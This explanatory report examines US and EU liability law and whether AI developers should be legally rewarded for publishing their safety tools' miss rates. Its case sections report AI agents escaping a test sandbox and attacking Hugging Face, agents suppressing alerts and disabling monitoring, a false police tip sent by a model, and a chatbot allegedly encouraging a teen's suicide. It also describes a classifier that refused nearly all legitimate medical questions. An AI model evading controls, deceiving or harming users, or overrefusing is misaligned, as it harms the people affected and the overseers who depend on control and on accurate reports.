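# Should AI Developers Be Legally Rewarded for Disclosing the Limits of Their Safety Tools?

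## How AI safety tools fail and how liability law works

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use safety tools to keep those models from causing harm. Some tools test a model before release, and others check requests and answers after release. All of them sometimes fail. A developer that measures and publishes these failures warns users and regulators, but also gives anyone the model later injures evidence of what the company knew. One proposed response is a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions, such as disclosing test results, from some or all liability. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the summary of an expert panel, lists safe harbours among six tools for reconciling innovation with public safety.

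Whether such a reward makes sense depends on how the tools fail and on what an injured person must prove in court. This section mainly describes the law in the United States, where state judges have made most of the relevant rules.

### Evaluations, classifiers and filters

An evaluation is a test, usually before release, of what a model can do or tends to do. For one evaluation described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used and to write questions about realistic mistakes in carrying them out. The model had to find what went wrong. Twelve experts took the same test, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 36.4%, the experts' 80th percentile score. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. Such a score gives a developer reason to think the model could help someone whose dangerous experiment had stalled.

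*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous ability before release.

A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. Staff write rules about which biology questions are acceptable, produce training examples from those rules, and train the classifier on the examples. It should allow a question about reading a blood test and flag one about designing a toxic molecule.

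A safety filter acts on the label a classifier assigns. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system sends it to a model with less knowledge of biology. Other filters refuse the request or cut a harmful passage from the answer. Developers usually combine several filters so that one may catch what another misses.

### Misses and false alarms

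A safety tool can miss a harmful case, which engineers call a false negative, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one, which they call a false positive. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the tool fails to catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Reducing unsafe answers tends to increase needless refusals. On OpenAI's own biology test prompts, GPT-6 Astra gave an unsafe answer to about 0.2% of the most severe requests, compared with 5.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. (These figures cover only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers that also guard it.) A developer can choose how to balance the two errors. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and that a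 wider "safety margin" blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer harmful ones.

False alarms also harm people, though less dramatically. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) then tested the model on standard medical questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. It refused 222 of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (17.4%) and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases (99.4%). Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model.

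Developers report some of their safety tools' failures in system cards, the public documents on a model's tests, safeguards and known limits. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic warned that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. Admitting to false alarms frustrates some customers, but a company that admits its classifiers fail to catch some harmful uses may be sued.

### Negligence and the price of care

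Tort law lets an injured person, the plaintiff, seek compensation in court from whoever caused the injury. Its default rule is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

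A plaintiff has to prove four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than was reasonable.
- **Causation.** The breach led to the injury. It is not enough that a developer skipped a test and that its model later did harm. The plaintiff must show that the test would have changed something, for instance that the developer would have added a safeguard.
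- **Injury.** The plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, above all harm to body or property.

Causation is harder to prove when a criminal used the developer's model to harm the victim. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and companies' own warnings about misuse make it look foreseeable. Some courts may still refuse to hear such suits, as some have done with suits against gun manufacturers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when a user jailbreaks a model, wording a request to get past its safeguards, the developer should be excused only if the jailbreak was sophisticated.

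For breach, the best-known yardstick is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose that retraining a filter costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. P × L is the reduction in risk times the loss, 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million. That exceeds the cost of retraining, so a developer that does not retrain is negligent. If retraining would cut the chance only to 0.8%, P × L is $1 million, and the developer may reasonably leave the filter as it is. A developer that has never measured its filter cannot tell which case applies.

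The burden of precaution (B) should include the loss to doctors and researchers whom a stricter filter turns away, as well as engineering costs. For catastrophic risks, though, the expected loss soon far exceeds B. Ramakrishnan imagines a possible $200 billion disaster and a developer with $5 billion in assets, which must choose between a $10 million safety programme that leaves a 1% risk and a $50 million one that leaves 0.5%. Spending the extra $40 million reduces the expected loss by $1 billion. The developer could never pay for the disaster itself, whatever a court ordered.

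Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they consider what "a reasonably careful person" would have done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also notes that scholars dispute the formula. A company cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

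### Recklessness, strict liability and defective products

A developer is reckless if it consciously disregards a serious and unjustified risk, whereas negligence requires only that it should have known better. The difference can greatly affect how much the developer has to pay, because US courts may award punitive damages for what the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, calls "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and are added to the ordinary damages that compensate for a loss. A document showing that the company knew of the danger is therefore useful to a plaintiff even when carelessness is easy to prove. Courts also recognise constructive knowledge, which they attribute to someone who should have found out. It can support a finding of negligence, but it is usually not enough for punitive damages.

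Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. Courts reserve this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, are reluctant to add to it.

A related body of law, product liability, covers companies that sell defective products. It is strict in name and partly in fact, though for some defects courts ask much the same questions as in negligence. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it. That category fits AI models badly, since every user gets the same model. The other two categories fit better:

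- A **design defect** is a danger in the design itself, typically one that a feasible alternative would have avoided. A filter that checks requests only in English, when a multilingual one was available at modest cost, might qualify.
- A **failure to warn** is the omission of a risk that users needed to know about. A hospital that buys the model for its laboratory, and never learns that the filter ignores requests in other languages, might bring this claim.

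A candid system card is a good defense against the hospital's claim, but not against the claim about design, which it may help prove. It also does little for a bystander who never used the model and had no chance to heed the warning.

Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds that no state's courts have clearly decided the question for software in general. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design to proceed.

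### Discovery and privilege

A test result that an AI developer leaves out of its system card can still come out in a lawsuit. During discovery, a stage of US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which for an AI developer can include test reports, internal messages and drafts. A plaintiff who starts with only evidence of an injury may therefore obtain the company's own estimate of its safety tool's miss rate.

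Privilege is the main exception. It keeps certain communications out of discovery and court, mainly confidential ones in which a client seeks legal advice. It generally protects the advice but not the underlying facts, so an engineer's routine measurement does not become secret just because a lawyer received a copy.

### What a legal reward can look like

Lawmakers can encourage disclosure in several ways, each with a different downside for the injured person. The table lists them roughly from the strongest protection to the weakest.

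| Form of reward | What the disclosing developer gains | What an injured person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nobody can sue it for the covered harm | The whole claim, even with proof of carelessness |
| Affirmative defence | It defeats the claim if it proves that it met the conditions | The whole claim, but only once the developer has proved its part |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that it took reasonable care until someone proves otherwise | The benefit of the doubt, and the cost of the extra evidence |
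| Cap on damages | It pays no more than a fixed sum | Every dollar of loss above the cap |
| Reduced regulatory penalty | It pays a smaller fine to the state | No compensation, though perhaps some deterrence |
| Use restriction | Nobody may use its report as evidence against it | One piece of evidence; the claim survives |

This order is rough, because the details can reverse it. A very low cap may hurt a badly injured person more than a presumption would. A presumption of reasonable care may change little, since a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would matter more if the statute required unusually strong proof to overturn it, or if courts adopted a proposal by Ramakrishnan to let juries find a developer negligent based on a model's flagrant misbehaviour alone.

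A well-known precedent for liability caps is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident to the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues credit the act with getting money to victims quickly. They also point out that a cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident causes, and that victims bear any losses above the cap unless the government covers them.

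An affirmative defence or an immunity would be a significant departure from ordinary practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with safety regulations as the minimum required of a company, so a company that has complied can still be found liable.

### A filter that may be missing something

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model to the public. The model has enough biological information to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so a classifier checks each request and a filter blocks those it flags. Two engineers notice that a few harmful requests, worded as routine laboratory troubleshooting, got through. They suspect there are more. Measuring the problem properly would take some weeks and a panel of biologists. If the filter has a gap, someone may use it to hurt people, and the victims may sue. The developer has four options.

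A developer can decline to measure how often its safety tool misses. Without a documented miss rate, a plaintiff will find it harder to show how large the gap was or what closing it would have achieved. But the plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have looked, and that a court should treat the company as if it knew what it would have found. The engineers' messages are also open to discovery, and a jury that reads them may decide that the company suspected a grave danger and chose not to find out.

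A company can measure how often its safety filter fails and keep the result private. It can then act on the result without revealing the weakness to the public or would-be attackers. If the company is sued, however, the plaintiffs will probably obtain the result in discovery and can use it to prove that the company had actual knowledge of the weakness. Customers who relied on the filter could also sue for failure to warn.

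A company that measures and publishes its filter's failure rate warns users and regulators, and can cite its candour as a sign of care. However, every future plaintiff can use the same figure to ask why the company kept offering a model whose filter it knew was unreliable. Publication also carries a security risk, which a developer can reduce by leaving out details. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards and withholds information that attackers could use.

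The last option is to measure the gap and fix it. Retraining the filter lowers P, which reduces the danger and weakens the case for negligence. It also costs money and probably raises the false-alarm rate, and some misses will remain. If the gap caused harm before the fix, the measurement shows when the company learned of the gap, and the plaintiff's lawyers will point to how long the company then took to fix it.

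## What the law does now when a developer knows and discloses

Suppose the developer with the leaky biology filter tests it and finds that it misses 4% of harmful requests when a user words them as laboratory troubleshooting. The developer publishes the figure in its system card and keeps the model on the market while engineers work on a fix. Five months later, someone gets past the filter this way and injures several people, who all sue. One of them works at a hospital that had bought the model, and the others have never used it.

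Few rulings settle who pays when an AI model causes harm or how careful its developer must be, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The best guide is therefore older case law about cars, tyres and asbestos.

### From system card to courtroom

The published figure helps the plaintiffs before trial. The complaint that opens a lawsuit has to set out plausible facts, and a judge can dismiss a suit based only on suspicion, usually before discovery. A plaintiff who can quote a miss rate from a system card is more likely to reach discovery.

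Plaintiffs can also show the figure to a jury. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what they assert, but Federal Rule of Evidence 801 exempts an opponent's own statements. The Florida Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, shows how useful public statements can be. The state's lawyers make their allegations about what OpenAI said in public "upon personal knowledge", and their other allegations only "upon information and belief".

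### Warnings and safer designs

Disclosure helps the developer most against a claim of failure to warn. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable when it sold the product. Once the developer has measured how much its filter misses, that gap is a known risk and the duty to warn applies. Publishing the figure can satisfy that duty if the warning is clear and reaches the people who need it. A number deep in a long system card may be enough for a hospital's technical staff, but it probably isn't enough for a teenager using a chatbot on a phone, and it doesn't help bystanders.

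The injured hospital worker could also claim that the filter was badly designed. Whether a warning defeats that claim depends partly on which version of the *Restatement* a state's courts follow. The 1965 version treats a product as free of defects if it carries a warning and is safe for anyone who follows the warning. Under the 1998 version, a warning cannot replace a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

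The Texas Supreme Court took the later view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. A divided court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because competitors already used a safer design. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes its filter's miss rate could still lose if a better filter was available at reasonable cost. The developer's position may be worse than the tyre maker's, because a criminal who wants to misuse the model has no reason to heed a warning.

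In California the developer's test records matter even more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer could use its false-alarm rate to show, for example, that a stricter filter would have turned away thousands of doctors and researchers. But the records help the plaintiff if they show that a cheap round of retraining would have halved the misses and blocked few legitimate questions.

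### What the figure proves about carelessness

In a negligence case, a developer that has published its tool's miss rate will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI made a version of that argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer cannot learn a particular user's intentions from a miss rate, but courts usually consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the disclosing developer has described the route the attacker took.

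The plaintiffs can also use the figure in the Learned Hand calculation, where it helps them estimate how much harm a better filter would have prevented. They still have to prove that a better filter would have stopped this attacker.

Kierans and colleagues argue that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. This finding reflects expert opinion about how courts behave, not a count of verdicts. It also concerns records of a company dealing with its risks. A record of a known gap that stayed open for five months helps a developer less, unless the developer can show what it did in the meantime, such as adding human review.

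In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for its makers' standard of care. A developer could then cite several well-tested layers of protection in its defense, even as the plaintiff pointed to the layer that the developer knew was weak.

### Recklessness and punitive damages

California allows punitive damages against a company that acted with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, and has to tie the misconduct to a senior decision-maker. If executives approved the publication of a safety tool's miss rate, that is strong evidence that they knew the tool's limits.

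The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). A 13-year-old boy was severely burned when another car rear-ended the Ford Pinto he was riding in, rupturing its fuel tank. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap fixes were available. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

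Unlike the AI developer, Ford had not told its customers about the tests, and that difference could help the developer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court listed "trickery, or deceit" among the factors that make conduct more blameworthy and support a larger award. Publishing the miss rate is good evidence that the developer did not deceive anyone, and it may persuade a jury that the developer was not indifferent to the danger. But it is no defence if the developer knew of a grave danger and decided that fixing it was not worth the money.

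### Choosing not to know

A developer that never measures its filter avoids creating this evidence, but it can still be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the science and test their own products. Under this standard, a court could find that the AI developer had constructive knowledge of the gap.

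Deliberate ignorance can count as actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out the test for this "willful blindness" in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court held that a company met this test when it copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

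Courts would have to extend that test to an injury case, but it suggests where the developer's risk lies. If its two engineers report that harmful requests are getting through, and a manager cancels the biologists' study so that nobody can confirm it, a plaintiff has good evidence of both parts of the test. If the study never got funding, the evidence is much weaker, and the developer may be negligent without being liable for punitive damages. The developer therefore still has some advantage in not investigating. There is evidence from other industries on whether companies act on that advantage.

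### Repairs after the accident

After the attack, the developer retrains the filter. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents the plaintiffs from using that retraining to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies might delay repairs if juries could treat each one as an admission of fault.

This is the closest thing in existing law to a general reward for acting on a known weakness, but it is narrow:

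- **Timing.** The rule covers only changes made after the plaintiff's injury. If the developer retrains the filter in June, a person hurt in May cannot use the change to prove fault, but a person hurt in July can. Since AI developers update their models constantly, the same fix will often fall on both sides of the line.
- **Purpose.** Plaintiffs may still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. If the developer claims that a better filter was not feasible, they may use the retraining to show that it was.
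- **Measurements.** Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. The published miss rate would therefore probably stay in evidence even if the retraining did not.
- **State law.** California has its own version of the rule, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's highest court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a repair out of evidence.

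The California exception matters because the state's courts are hearing many of the main cases against AI developers.

### Overstating a safeguard

A developer can also get into legal trouble for publishing a figure that overstates how well its safety tool works. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

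The agency has applied this rule to claims about AI accuracy. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. Both companies settled.

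Disclosing an accurate miss rate is good protection against such claims, as long as the company's advertising is consistent with it. Disclosing a 4% miss rate in a system card will not excuse advertising complete protection on a sales page. A developer could also mislead customers by presenting a figure from easy test cases as the rate for all requests.

### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's safeguards. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

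The parents' case relies heavily on what OpenAI's safety tools detected. They allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. If that is true, the classifier worked much of the time, and OpenAI failed to act on its output. The parents also make an argument about a feasible safer design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argue that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for self-harm.

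On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It also said they had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The post warned parents and users about a real weakness, but it also gave the plaintiffs an admission that closely matched their theory, since Adam had talked to ChatGPT for months.

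OpenAI wrote the post four months after Adam's death, so it does not by itself show what the company knew while he was alive. But OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which gives the plaintiffs a reason to demand earlier test results in discovery. The rule against using later repairs to prove fault would probably not keep the admission out, because it describes a weakness and not a change to the product.

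In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

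A plaintiff injured after October 2025 could cite the 1.2 million figure to show that the danger was plainly foreseeable, and the 9% of unsatisfactory answers to show that OpenAI knew the problem persisted. The plaintiff could also argue that the improvement from 77% to 91% suggests a safer model was feasible, and ask why it did not come sooner. OpenAI can answer that it found a serious problem, worked on it with clinicians, reported its progress and deliberately tested the hardest cases. This is evidence of reasonable care that a company with no figures could not offer.

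The Raines have also relied on successive versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. That same month they used these to amend their complaint, alleging that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam's death. The amendment moved their case from recklessness towards intentional misconduct.

OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer, it blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, noted that its terms of use forbid users from bypassing safeguards, and argued that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

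The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' suit is part of that group. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The claims about what OpenAI knew are allegations that no jury has tested.

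### California v. OpenAI

California has brought a different kind of case. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

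California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

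In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the company knew of the danger. His evidence of deception is the company's assurances that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. The warnings and assurances are most damaging in combination, because they suggest that OpenAI understood the risk and misdescribed its protection against it.

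Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint also cites two disclosures OpenAI made after the attack. In October, the company revealed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The use of these disclosures in the lawsuit gives other companies a reason to hesitate before publishing similar findings.

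Yet Bonta also attacks OpenAI for disclosing too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI told the public of only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Publishing the other incidents might have given the state more evidence of danger, but it would have closed the gap between the two numbers.

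OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. On 23 November, a week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported further comments by Bonta but no ruling. The claims of foreseeability and deception remain allegations.

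Unlike a negligence plaintiff, the state does not have to prove that a particular person was hurt. It is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for marketing pelvic mesh implants without properly disclosing risks it knew about. A safe harbour that covered only tort claims would leave a developer exposed to such suits.

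Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law a few days before the state filed its own case. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), includes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police among its incidents. Anthropic had disclosed the tip itself, as Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) notes, and the nonprofits sued about a month later.

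Florida's broader case over ChatGPT combines deceptive-practice claims with negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September.

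### The European Union's approach

Liability under European law will soon depend much less on what a developer knew. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, which settles a question US courts have left open.

Liability under the directive does not require fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other laws.

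In the filter example, disclosing the filter's limits would do little to help the developer in a European court. The court could consider the warning in the system card, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer also could not reduce what it owes the victims by pointing out that a criminal contributed to the harm.

The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to benefit from withholding information. European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs less access to evidence than US discovery does. Now a plaintiff who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

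Courts will also presume a defect when the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or when it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Another presumption covers technically complex products, and claimants in AI cases will probably use it often. If proof remains excessively difficult even after the manufacturer has handed over its evidence, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and good test records would be an obvious way to do so.

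One defence does depend on knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. A developer that measures a gap in its filter has shown that the gap was discoverable. By publishing its method, it may also weaken the defence for competitors whose filters have the same flaw. Member states may abolish this defence, within limits.

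National governments may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability under the directive, so a country that wanted to reward disclosure with immunity or a cap on damages would first have to persuade the EU to change the law.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Some countries may miss the deadline, as France did by about ten years with the previous directive, from 1985. In a country without a new law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Judges there would have to interpret the existing law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows. Models already on the market stay under the older rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

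### The effect of disclosure, doctrine by doctrine

The table assumes that a developer measures its miss rate accurately, publishes it and keeps the model on the market.

| Doctrine | Effect of disclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn (US) | Helps | A clear warning can satisfy the duty to customers, though it does nothing for bystanders |
| Negligence: foreseeability | Hurts | The developer has described the danger in advance |
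| Negligence: reasonable care | Helps or hurts | Testing is evidence of care, but leaving a known gap open is evidence of carelessness |
| Recklessness and punitive damages | Mostly hurts | The figure proves knowledge, though candour counts against a finding of deceit |
| Design defect (US) | Little help, may hurt | In many states a warning does not excuse a poor design, and the figure can help prove one |
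| Constructive knowledge and wilful blindness | Helps | Nobody can accuse the developer of refusing to look |
| Later repairs (Rule 407) | Usually no difference | The rule can exclude the repair, but usually not the measurement |
| Deceptive practices | Helps | An accurate figure corrects false impressions, unless the advertising contradicts it |
| Public nuisance | Helps or hurts | The state can use the figure to show knowledge, and the developer can use it to show cooperation |
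| Defect (EU) | Little difference | Liability does not depend on fault, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe |
| Presumption of defect for withholding evidence (EU) | No difference | The developer must give the evidence to the court, whether or not it has published it |
| State-of-knowledge defence (EU) | Hurts | The measurement shows that the defect was discoverable |

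## The case for reducing liability when developers disclose

A developer that publishes its safety filter's miss rate helps customers, regulators and competitors, but takes on most of the legal risk. Supporters of a legal reward want to correct that imbalance by reducing or eliminating what the developer owes when an error it disclosed hurts someone.

### Who knows about errors and who can catch them

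A developer knows things about its model that others can't easily find out. It can run hundreds of thousands of test cases and see the training data and hidden instructions. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on the market, as Okonkwo and colleagues did with Fable 5, but they see only its answers. A doctor may see a rare error once in a career and not recognise it.

Users who learn of a weakness can often guard against it with little effort. Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend 1,000 drug doses a week. The model errs in 4% of the 50 cases that involve severe kidney disease and in 0.1% of the other 950, so it makes about three errors a week, two of them in kidney patients. A pharmacist needs five minutes to check a dose, so checking all 1,000 would take 83 hours. If the developer has disclosed the weakness, the pharmacist can check only the kidney patients' doses, which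 takes about four hours and catches roughly two-thirds of the errors.

Supporters add that licensed professionals are often the best people to catch a mistake. A doctor can examine the patient, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Economists who study tort law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. US law follows similar reasoning for prescription drugs, where a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor. But that rule covers only claims about warnings, so it doesn't help a company that sells a contaminated drug.

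Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, included these arguments in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). According to the bill's findings, professionals need clear information about the AI tools they use, and unclear liability holds back adoption. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a press release from her office, adds that differing state standards discourage investment. The same uncertainty could discourage disclosure, since a company lawyer who can't predict how courts will treat a published failure rate has good reason to advise against publishing it. That is plausible, but neither the bill nor the press release gives an example.

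The argument about self-protection is strongest when the reader of the disclosure can prevent the harm. A doctor who knows about a dosing error, for example, can protect the patient. But people living near the target of a chemical attack cannot use the fact that a filter misses 4% of harmful requests to protect themselves, and the figure may help the attacker.

### The RISE Act, clause by clause

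Lummis introduced the bill, S. 2081, on 12 June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with transparency requirements.

The shield is an immunity, so nobody could sue the developer over the errors it covers. It applies when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve a client. Such a professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement when using tools like AI. Lummis's office gives doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as examples. A teenager talking to ChatGPT at home is not anyone's client, so the bill would not have affected the Raines' suit. It also would not protect a developer when a criminal gets past its biology filter. The bill defines "developer" much more broadly, including a company that only sells someone else's model under its own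 brand.

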